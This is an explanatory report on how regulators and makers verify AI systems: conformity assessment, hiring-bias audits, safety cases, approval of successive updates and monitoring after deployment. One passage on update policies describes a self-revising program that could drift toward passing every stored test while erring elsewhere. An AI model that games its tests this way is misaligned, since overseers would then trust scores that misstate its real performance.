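Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, a provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. Hiring programs and most other uses in Annex III follow this procedure. When a notified body does the assessment, it examines the quality management system and documentation. It can also obtain the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's tests are not convincing. For products such as medical devices, the assessment follows existing product law.

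Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception within Annex III. Their providers can choose internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Since CEN and CENELEC have barely begun the standard on accuracy, many of these providers may need a notified body when the duties begin in December 2027. But the notified body will have no official error rate to apply either, so it will have little basis for rejecting a low threshold that a provider has justified well.

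In type approval, a maker submits a representative vehicle and its documents to an authority, whose certificate then covers every vehicle of that type. Under the 1958 agreement, one country's certificate is valid in the others, so road users in all of them depend on the skill of the authority that granted it. Switzerland asked during the drafting whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that receive approved vehicles. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Britain's representative answers that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The Alliance claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the global technical regulation. Its members would rather avoid such assessments, but if the claim is even partly right, an authority may have to rely on the maker to explain its own evidence.

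In the United States, vehicle makers certify that their products meet the federal standards, which by law must be objective enough for makers to check compliance themselves. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives, so makers must certify features such as brakes and seat belts, but not the driving. NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the GTR into its own regulations.

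Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require independent assessment if it adopts safety cases. It warns that a safety case could otherwise become a "documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides what is safe enough. The Alliance would prefer that the agency review documents and audit companies without delaying sales. It argues that outside review cannot remove the subjectivity of a safety case. That is true, but an outside reviewer, unlike the maker, is not trying to bring the product to market.

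### Hiring audits in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor examine the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law does not require anyone to decide whether the tool passes.

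The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group, the figure to which the four-fifths rule applies. If the tool selects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median of all candidates. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require the auditor to examine age or disability, or to check that high scorers do the job well.

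Calculating the impact ratio from the median score can hide how the employer actually selects candidates. Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 320 men and 180 women score above the median. The rates are 53.3% and 45%, so the published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.84 for women. But the employer has time to interview only the 50 highest scorers, of whom 40 are men and 10 are women. The interview rates are 6.7% and 2.5%, a ratio of 0.38.

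Local Law 144 also has no pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.38 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though rejected candidates might sue under other laws. The city apparently expected publicity to discourage employers from using tools with low ratios, which can work only if employers publish their results.

Few employers have published the bias audits described in New York City's law on automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output replaces human judgement, overrides it or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. An outsider therefore cannot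 tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. People in the field also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

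The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, but this is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, because the city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

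### Objections to deciding by argument

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to notice the evidence that supports this. The standard example of this confirmation bias is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser had supported the sign-off without checking the case properly.

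Waymo tries to guard against this bias. Favarò and colleagues say that the people who write its safety case are independent of those who develop and run the methods it examines, and that another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting engineers review their own work, but they all work for a company that earns money when a release goes ahead. Outside assessors often have a milder form of the same problem. Notified bodies and auditors of hiring tools depend on fees from the companies they assess, and a company can usually switch to another assessor. A government authority does not have to please its applicants in the same way, but it may know much less about the technology than they do.

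The Alliance says that extensive documentation can take engineers away from safety work and slow down improvements, and that duties without a benchmark, such as covering every "reasonably foreseeable" scenario, create an "infinite test space". It therefore asks for objective, scenario-based criteria. Yet it also says it is too early to write the careful-driver comparison into law, and recommends relying in the meantime on "absence of unreasonable risk", which is no more measurable. Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, also asks for objective criteria. In its survey of American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% supported it somewhat. Such a test could have a clear pass mark, which would make it possible to fail a vehicle without a long argument.

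Defenders of safety cases reply that no single test could settle the matter. Favarò and colleagues say this of each of their own methods, and it is hard to dispute. A vehicle could pass a vision test and still drive badly, and road tests before release cannot establish a rate of one death in ten million hours. Without a safety case, someone would still have to weigh the same incomplete evidence, but reviewers could not see the reasoning. In the shuttle example, a written argument at least lets a reviewer ask about bag straps.

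This is a good reason to use judgement when combining evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold the numbers that exist. Waymo already sets its targets before each evaluation, so it could share them confidentially with an authority then. The authority would then know whether the release had met them and which missed targets the Safety Board had decided to overlook.

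## When the system itself changes: updates and continued learning

Waymo's Safety Board judges one release at a time, and the IDx-DR trial tested one locked program. Once the maker retrains a system, that evidence is about the earlier version. An engineer who changes the code for a car's wipers can usually show that the brakes don't use it. A neural network isn't divided into separate parts in this way, because training adjusts millions of parameters together, and many of them affect the response to almost any input. A developer who adds photographs of cyclists at night may therefore also change how the network responds to pedestrians at noon.

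Changing the language model that a system runs on can greatly change its error rate. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cite an AI agent that tests hypotheses and should report a false finding at most 10% of the time. On one benchmark, it reported one 8.2% of the time when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% of the time when it ran on Claude Haiku 3.5.

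A milder case is Fibresolve, a program that looks for a lung-scarring disease in chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the program's first and second versions on the same 300 patients. The two versions disagreed on ten patients. The published error rates imply that the second version was right on eight of these and wrong on two, so it was more accurate overall but made mistakes that the first version had not.

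Failure-free hours from the old version therefore count toward the new version only to the extent that someone can show the two behave alike. This is why, in Zhao and colleagues' road example, the extra miles a new version needed rose steeply with the assessor's doubts about it.

### Locked, retrained and learning systems

A locked system stays the same until its maker replaces it. With periodic retraining, the maker trains a new version on newer data, tests it and releases it. In continuous learning, software changes the system while it is in use, without a person reviewing each change.

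Medical AI on the market is generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising such devices after release. The law encourages this. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that in the EU, the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a static model. A locked model is easier to verify, but its known faults go uncorrected and it does not learn from new patient data.

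### How a series of approvals can fail

If a regulator lets a maker update its system any number of times, provided each new version passes a test against the previous one, the system can pass every test and still end up bad.

Small losses in performance can add up over successive updates. No test can show that two versions are exactly equal, so testers usually allow the new one to be slightly worse, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 2 percentage points and a program starts with a sensitivity of 87%, five updates can all pass and still lower it to 77%. The program then misses 230 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 130. This is the largest drop the rule permits over five updates, and a version that is exactly 2 points worse has only a small chance of passing a well-designed test. A version that is 1 point worse is more likely to pass, however,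 and losses of that size also accumulate.

**False approvals accumulate.** Suppose a maker proposes twenty updates, all of them unacceptable, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If only four of the twenty are unacceptable, it is 19%. A regulator can limit the total by making each test stricter than the last. In the scheme that Sun and colleagues use, update number r gets an error allowance of roughly

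6δ / (π²r²)

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many updates follow. If δ is 5%, the first update is allowed a 3% chance of wrongly passing and the twentieth a 0.0076% chance. For a test that permits no failures, the twentieth update then needs about 2.7 times as many cases as the first. The extra cases are fairly easy to generate in a simulator but hard to collect if every case is a patient with a rare disease.

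**Choosing between versions on a reused test set inflates the winner's score.** Suppose twenty versions all have a true sensitivity of 87%, and the maker tests each on the same 200 patients with the disease. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the best of the twenty will typically score about 91%. If the maker releases that version and quotes its score, it reports a gain of about four points that is due only to chance. This calculation assumes that the versions make independent errors. Related versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.

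The leak gets worse if developers see which cases a version got wrong and train the next one to handle them. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, a version that gives the same answers as a sound method on every stored test case and errs on everything else, so it would pass every time. No honest developer would build this, but a program that revises itself and keeps whatever raises its score could move some way towards it without anyone intending that.

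### Policies for approving updates

Drug researchers call the gradual loss through repeated non-inferiority tests "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A hypothetical manufacturer proposed a new version in every round, and the simulation applied different policies for approving it. To pass, a version had to be no more than 5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity, and better on at least one of them.

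In one simulation, the proposals slowly got worse over 200 rounds. Each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. In a third, every proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use.

| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals | Average sensitivity, improving proposals |
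|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

In the first simulation, the policy that compared each update only with the last approved version accepted about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing updates with the original version prevented this loss but failed in the second simulation, where it allowed the program to lose most of its gains after improving well beyond the original.

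The policy in the last row did well in both. It requires each new version to pass a comparison with every previously approved version, and it caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any stretch of about fifteen rounds. It uses only newly collected cases, which prevents information from leaking from the test set. Feng and colleagues got similar results with a variant that restores some of the error budget whenever a version proves clearly superior.

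A strict approval policy can delay good updates. In the third simulation, it averaged 1.8 points lower than comparing each update with the last version. The paper's text reports a four-point loss in the final model, but its table shows almost identical final models and a difference only in earlier versions. The gap was far larger in a fourth simulation, where the program learned from accumulating data. The strict policy averaged a sensitivity of 82.5%, against 92.2% for approving every update. That program started with only 20 training cases, so almost every update was a real improvement, which is much less likely for a device already on sale.

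The policy also needs new cases with reliable answers in every round, at least 200 in most of these simulations. For a cancer test whose result doctors can confirm only after 30 months, a round would take years. The guarantee also assumes a constant population. When Feng and colleagues made the better version change over time, the strict policy averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that can cope with such shifts.

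Even in a constant population, the budget refills as old rounds drop out of the window, so about two bad approvals could still occur over 150 rounds. Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Reusing old cases and simulating new ones

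Where new cases are scarce, a maker may have to reuse a test set. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a safer way to do this, the "reusable holdout", in *Science* in 2015. Developers never see the test set. They submit a model to a gatekeeper program, which compares the model's scores on the training data and the test set. If the scores are close, the program returns only the training score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the test cases. If the scores differ by more than a set amount, it returns the test score with random noise added.

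In one of their experiments the labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Reusing the test set in the ordinary way gave an estimated accuracy of about 63%, while using the gatekeeper gave about 50%.

The noise makes small improvements harder to detect, and the gatekeeper can reveal only a limited number of large differences before the test set is used up. The method also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones. Feng and colleagues add that it cannot evaluate an update that uses information nobody recorded for the old cases. The second version of Fibresolve uses lung function measurements, but 29 of the 300 test patients had none, so the program falls back on the old model for them.

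Sun and colleagues avoid reusing data by simulating a new set for every update. Their systems are AI agents that analyse data, for example to decide whether a generic drug product reaches the bloodstream as the original does. A false approval means declaring two products equivalent when they are not. Before each update, a validator freezes the new version and runs it on new simulated studies of products known to differ. The version goes into use only if an upper confidence bound on its false approval rate stays below the limit in every scenario. Because the error allowances shrink, the chance of ever releasing a version that exceeds the limit stays below a fixed 0.5%, however many updates anyone proposes.

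The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of twenty runs. Without validation, error rates exceeded the 5% target, reaching 9.8% for the drug studies and 18.3% for an agent that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. With validation, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates could have given them.

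This is the strongest guarantee of the three, but it holds only for the simulated scenarios. A statistician can simulate a drug study from well-understood distributions, but nobody can be as confident that generated photographs of diseased retinas match future patients. Driving simulators have the credibility problems that the European Commission's assessment is meant to control.

### The FDA's change control plans

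In the United States, a maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The plan is optional, as agency staff stressed in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

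The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. (The FDA lists a version dated August 2025 as the current one.)

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether people or software will put it into effect.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change. It contains the acceptance criteria.
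- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The guidance gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must be no more than a stated margin below the original device's. If it meets both criteria, the maker can release it, update the labelling and record the change. Otherwise, the maker must record the failure and keep the old version.

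If the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker cannot advertise this under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A plan cannot cover changes to a device's intended use or most changes to its indications, meaning the patients and conditions it is for. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan without a new submission risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

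To keep small permitted losses from adding up over successive updates, the FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original and the last one. Feng and colleagues' second simulation suggests that this leaves a gap. A device that had improved from 70% to 80% could slip back to 70% in small steps and pass both comparisons every time. Comparing each new version with the best one so far would catch this decline.

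False approvals get less attention. Makers have to specify a statistical test for each change, but the guidance recommends no error budget for the whole series. It also permits a second test if the maker finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is sensible when a server crashed during the test, but every extra attempt gives a bad update another chance to pass. The guidance does not forbid reusing test data, but makers are expected to keep the data away from developers and, if they plan to use it several times, to explain how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it.

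Using language models to grade other models' answers is a newer source of leakage. If a maker picks the update that the grader scores highest, that score is no longer independent evidence that the update is good. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such graders. The paper proposes that makers get an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way.

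### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve's second version shows how much a plan can permit. Its maker, IMVARIA, added a second neural network of a different type, and the patient's age, sex and lung function as inputs, without needing a new submission. Three of the five authors reporting the results work for IMVARIA.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% (34.4% to 55.3%) | 30% |
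| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% (83.0% to 91.7%) | 80% |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 points, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say they based on the lower confidence limit of version 1's results (31.0% for sensitivity). A margin derived this way reflects how small the first trial was, not how much loss patients can safely tolerate. A version that lost the full 10 points of sensitivity would miss almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 found.

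The margin made no difference this time, because version 2 scored slightly better on both measures. The fixed minimums also give some protection against a series of small losses, since every version has to exceed them.

IMVARIA tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1, and trained both versions on other people. Using the same patients makes the comparison precise, and reusing them once probably leaks little information about them into development. By a fifth update, however, the company would be choosing a version knowing how four earlier ones had done on those 300 patients, and results from new patients would be much better evidence.

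### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use the option. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The public documents list the planned changes for 90% of the plans and mention a protocol for 83% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

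*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reported a different count, with 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. Inconsistent FDA records may partly explain the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the public database and the device's summary disagreed for nine of them.

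Most of the planned changes in radiology are retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of deterioration that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital cannot check this before it buys the device.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

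This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write that sensitivity will stay between 85% and 95%, or only that the system will "adapt to local data".

The bigger difference is who reviews the description. The FDA reviews every American plan before it takes effect. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring program usually assesses its own conformity, so it would both write and approve the limits on its program's future changes. A market surveillance authority could object only after the program had started to change.

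The EU's existing medical device law has its own rules on significant changes, which do not match the AI Act's definition. A proposed reform would add change control plans to that law. According to the paper *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, these plans are unlikely to help the most innovative products, because their makers often cannot predict which changes they will want.

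### Updates to vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates to vehicles since 2021. Manufacturers must run a software update management system, which an approval authority audits and certifies for up to three years. Before each update, they must assess whether the new software affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, they must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. They must also record which software is in each vehicle and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

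These rules make it possible to tell which version was driving when a crash happened, but they do not specify how much evidence a retrained driving model needs before the authority accepts it. If a maker retrained its model every week and the authority took two months to review each version, eight or nine newer versions would be waiting by the end of the first review.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a way to avoid this at a UN working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises the group's papers, authorities would audit a maker's "AI management system", meaning its procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring vehicles on the road. The maker then would not need a new approval for each model update, and the UN would not need to write special tests for AI.

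The Dutch proposal would let makers correct faults quickly, which matters when the fault is dangerous. But it is a process standard, and a maker with excellent procedures can still release a version that detects fewer pedestrians. Sun and colleagues' procedure limits the risk over any number of updates, so an auditor who confirms that a maker follows it learns much more about future versions than one who confirms only that the maker has a documented testing process. An authority that adopts the Dutch proposal could therefore require a fixed reference version, an error budget for the whole series of updates and new test cases for each update.

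The same month, Japan raised a related problem with end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model to detect objects, predict their movements and plan the route. Most automated vehicles use separate components for these tasks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan sees advantages in end-to-end systems, including more flexible responses and less need for detailed maps, but worries that investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause after an accident. Japan proposes that the UN group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

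End-to-end models make updates harder to verify, though the paper's summary does not mention updates. A maker that retrains only a pedestrian detector can keep its evidence about the route planner, provided it tests how the two work together. A single model has no unchanged part to which the old evidence could still apply. The maker also cannot be sure that retraining has removed the cause of a crash if nobody can find that cause.

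### Learning while in use

Of these rules, only the AI Act and the FDA's guidance explicitly provide for a system that changes itself in use, and neither explains how to verify one. Article 43(4) of the AI Act lets the provider set the limits. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that makers set boundaries for these updates and discuss them with the agency first. Regulation 156 is written for separate updates that a maker can identify and assess. The Dutch proposal would remove the need to approve each update, but its published summary does not specify whether a vehicle may learn on the road.

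Continued learning makes error rates hard to verify, partly because each version of a program may handle too few cases. Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, but if a program changes after every patient, no version handles more than one. Local learning adds to the problem because a program that adapts separately to each of 200 hospitals soon exists in 200 versions, each with its own error rate.

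One solution is to restrict what the system can learn, and then test the worst case. Sun and colleagues prove that if one of their agents can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, it will falsely approve no more often than a rule that approves whenever any one of those analyses would. Testers can check that rule once, and the developer can then replace the language model that chooses the analysis without testing again.

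The same reasoning applies to a screening program that keeps its scoring model locked but adjusts its cut-off to each clinic, within a range of 35 to 45. It misses the most disease at 45 and raises the most false alarms at 35. If testers find that its sensitivity at 45 and its specificity at 35 are high enough, every setting in between meets both thresholds for the same patients. The program has to be better than one with a single fixed cut-off because it must pass at both ends of the range.

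If a network can adjust all its parameters, its maker cannot test every possible setting. The maker can use software to freeze each candidate version, test it and release it without human review, but each test still requires new cases for which someone has established the right answer.

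## When conditions change: monitoring after deployment

A program can stop meeting its threshold even if nobody updates it. Its error rates depend on the cases it receives, and those cases change when hospitals buy new equipment, diseases spread or people behave differently. Engineers call this drift, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others.

| What changes | Example | Can a user notice without knowing the right answers? |
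|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A clinic buys a new X-ray machine | Usually, because the scores shift |
| The prevalence of the condition | A second screening round finds fewer cases than the first | Partly, because the share of flagged cases shifts |
| The relation between input and answer | A new disease causes the same symptoms as the old one | Not reliably |
| Behaviour that the system influences | Applicants rewrite their CVs to suit a ranking program | Not reliably |

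If only the prevalence changes, and sick people look the same to the program as before, simple arithmetic can correct a calibrated score:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds at the old prevalence)

Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 5%. A patient with a score of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.25 × (0.053/0.111) = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. A clinic that flags every score above 15% would still flag this patient if it kept the old scores, although the true risk is now below 15%.

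No such formula exists when the relation between input and answer changes. Many American hospitals use a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from signs such as fever and a fast pulse. In 2020 Covid-19 began to cause the same signs. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since Covid patients were often very ill. But the University of Michigan's hospital considered so many spurious that it stopped using the program in April 2020.

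A system can also change its own data. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a crime-forecasting algorithm to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to districts where police had already recorded many offences, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Officers who patrol those districts more will record more offences there, so the forecasts will seem accurate.

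### One cut-off on three machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss breast screening programme. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 and was licensed for all three types of X-ray machine in use. For each type, they looked for the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

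| | All machines | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 23 | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at a cut-off of 23 | 18.6% | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at a cut-off of 23 | 83.8% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Flagged at each machine's own cut-off | 12.7% | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at each machine's own cut-off | 85.4% | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

With separate cut-offs, the program would have flagged about 1,300 fewer women and found two more cancers. One of the six sites replaced its machine during the study. On these figures, if a site moved from Siemens to Philips and kept a cut-off of 23, the share of women flagged would drop from 23.5% to 5.0%. The program would then miss a third of cancers instead of a tenth, and staff might welcome the lighter workload without realising this.

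A new cut-off did not fully solve the problem on the Philips machines, where the program still missed 8 of 35 cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that the program was trained on too few Philips images, since its maker used mostly images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They suggest that screening programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

The benefit of separate cut-offs is probably somewhat overstated, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested them on the same mammograms. They had too few cancers to split the data. Only 21 of the women examined on GE machines had cancer, so the 95% interval for sensitivity on those machines runs from 70% to 99%. A single clinic that sets its own cut-off will often have even fewer cancer cases.

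The method also implicitly sets how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. In the whole sample, which included 130 cancers, missing one lowers the sum of sensitivity and specificity as much as 173 false alarms do. The figure is 158 for the Siemens machines and 244 for the GE machines, only because cancer was rarer among the women examined on the GE machines. A programme that wants to treat all women alike would have to choose one figure first and then derive each machine's cut-off from it.

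Separate cut-offs can also confuse radiologists who read images from several machines. The median score for cancers found by screening was 28 on Philips machines and about 75 on the other two types. A radiologist used to Siemens images could easily dismiss a score of 28 on a Philips image.

An AI program's performance can change even if the clinic keeps the same machines. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial program on three years of mammograms from one British region. After a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment, the share of women the unchanged program would have recalled roughly tripled. The researchers needed a separate cut-off for each version of the equipment's software. A hospital that reviews only changes to its AI program would not have expected the increase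 in recalls.

### Setting an alarm

To catch such a change, someone has to choose an indicator, find out the true outcomes, set an alarm limit and decide what happens when the limit is reached. Suppose a screening network uses missed cases as its indicator and accepts ten a month. If the true rate is exactly ten, chance alone will push the count above ten in about 42% of months, so staff would soon ignore an alarm set at 11. The alarm limit therefore has to be further above the acceptance threshold.

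If misses are independent of one another, their monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of an alarm at any limit.

| True misses per month | Chance of an alarm at 16 or more | Average wait | Chance of an alarm at 20 or more | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (acceptable) | 5% | 21 months | 0.3% | 24 years |
| 12 | 16% | 6 months | 2% | 4 years |
| 15 | 43% | 2.3 months | 12% | 8 months |
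| 20 | 84% | 1.2 months | 53% | 1.9 months |

An alarm set at 16 detects a doubled rate in 84% of months and gives a false alarm about every 21 months. That may be acceptable for one network, but a maker that monitors 50 such networks separately would get two or three false alarms a month. Setting the alarm at 20 almost eliminates false alarms, but a 50% rise then goes unnoticed for eight months on average, which means about 40 extra misses.

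A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, is better at catching small, lasting increases. Each month the network adds the number of misses above 12 to the total, or subtracts the number below 12, and never lets the total fall below zero. If the alarm is set at 10, counts of 14, 15, 13, 15 and 14 bring the total to 2, 5, 6, 9 and 11, so the alarm sounds in the fifth month, although no month reached 16.

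A system can stop meeting its threshold without triggering an alarm. A month with exactly ten misses is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 17 misses a month.

Rare events are much harder to monitor. If a standard allows one event a year, the same test needs ten years of data to reach an expected count of ten. An alarm set at three events in one year could be used instead. It would give a false alarm in 8% of years but detect a doubled rate in only 32%, so a doubling would take about three years to notice. A tenfold increase would almost certainly trigger the alarm in the first year.

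The network should decide how to respond to an alarm before one occurs, when nobody has a reason to explain the result away. It might have experts review recent cases and check for changes in equipment at 16 misses in a month, and suspend the program at 25. A system that averages ten misses a month would reach 25 about once in 1,800 years, while one that averages 30 would reach it in 84% of months.

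### Late, missing and hidden outcomes

These calculations assume that someone counts every miss soon after it happens. In cancer screening, a miss may go unnoticed until the patient develops symptoms. When Blum and colleagues published results in August 2026 for women screened in 2022 and 2023, they still lacked complete figures for cancers that appeared in the second year after screening. If misses double from ten to twenty a month and each takes two years to discover, the program will have missed about 250 extra cases by the time the alarm sounds.

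Experts can shorten the delay by re-examining a random sample of the cases the program cleared, but this takes a lot of work. At the machine-specific cut-offs, the Swiss data contain 19 missed cancers among about 19,800 unflagged mammograms, so experts who re-read 1,000 of these would find at most about one cancer. They can find more by re-reading a larger share of the cases just below the cut-off, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

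Some outcomes are never observed. An employer that uses a program to screen applicants, for example, doesn't learn how well those it rejects would have worked, so it can measure the program's errors only among the people it hired. It could occasionally interview applicants whom the program ranked low, which would reveal some of the program's mistakes and give those applicants a chance.

Treatment can distort the record as well. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help. A program warns doctors about 80 of them, and treatment saves 50 of the 80. The records then show 50 patients who deteriorated, 30 of whom the program had flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 60% instead of 80%. The 50 patients saved by treatment look like false alarms. Conversely, if a nurse notices most of the patients the program missed, and they recover, the records omit those misses and the program looks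 better than it is. To separate the program's performance from the staff's, a reviewer has to judge each patient's condition at the time of the warning rather than the outcome.

When outcomes are slow to arrive, users can at least monitor inputs and outputs. A clinic that reads 1,000 mammograms a month and normally flags 12.7% expects 127 flags, give or take about 20. A drop to a rate of 50 a month would be noticeable within days. But the share flagged can stay constant while the program flags the wrong people, so monitoring it cannot replace checking outcomes, though a change is a reason to check them sooner.

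### Near misses as early warnings

Road safety has the same problem with rare outcomes. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses and risky behaviour, are more frequent and may give earlier warning. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a report by the British transport research organisation TRL, concludes that one measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and that a regulator needs both kinds of indicator.

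The European Commission presented a test of several leading indicators to a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of filmed volunteers from which Olleja and colleagues also took their near-crashes. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well an indicator separates crashes from normal driving. It is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision had an AUC of 0.832.

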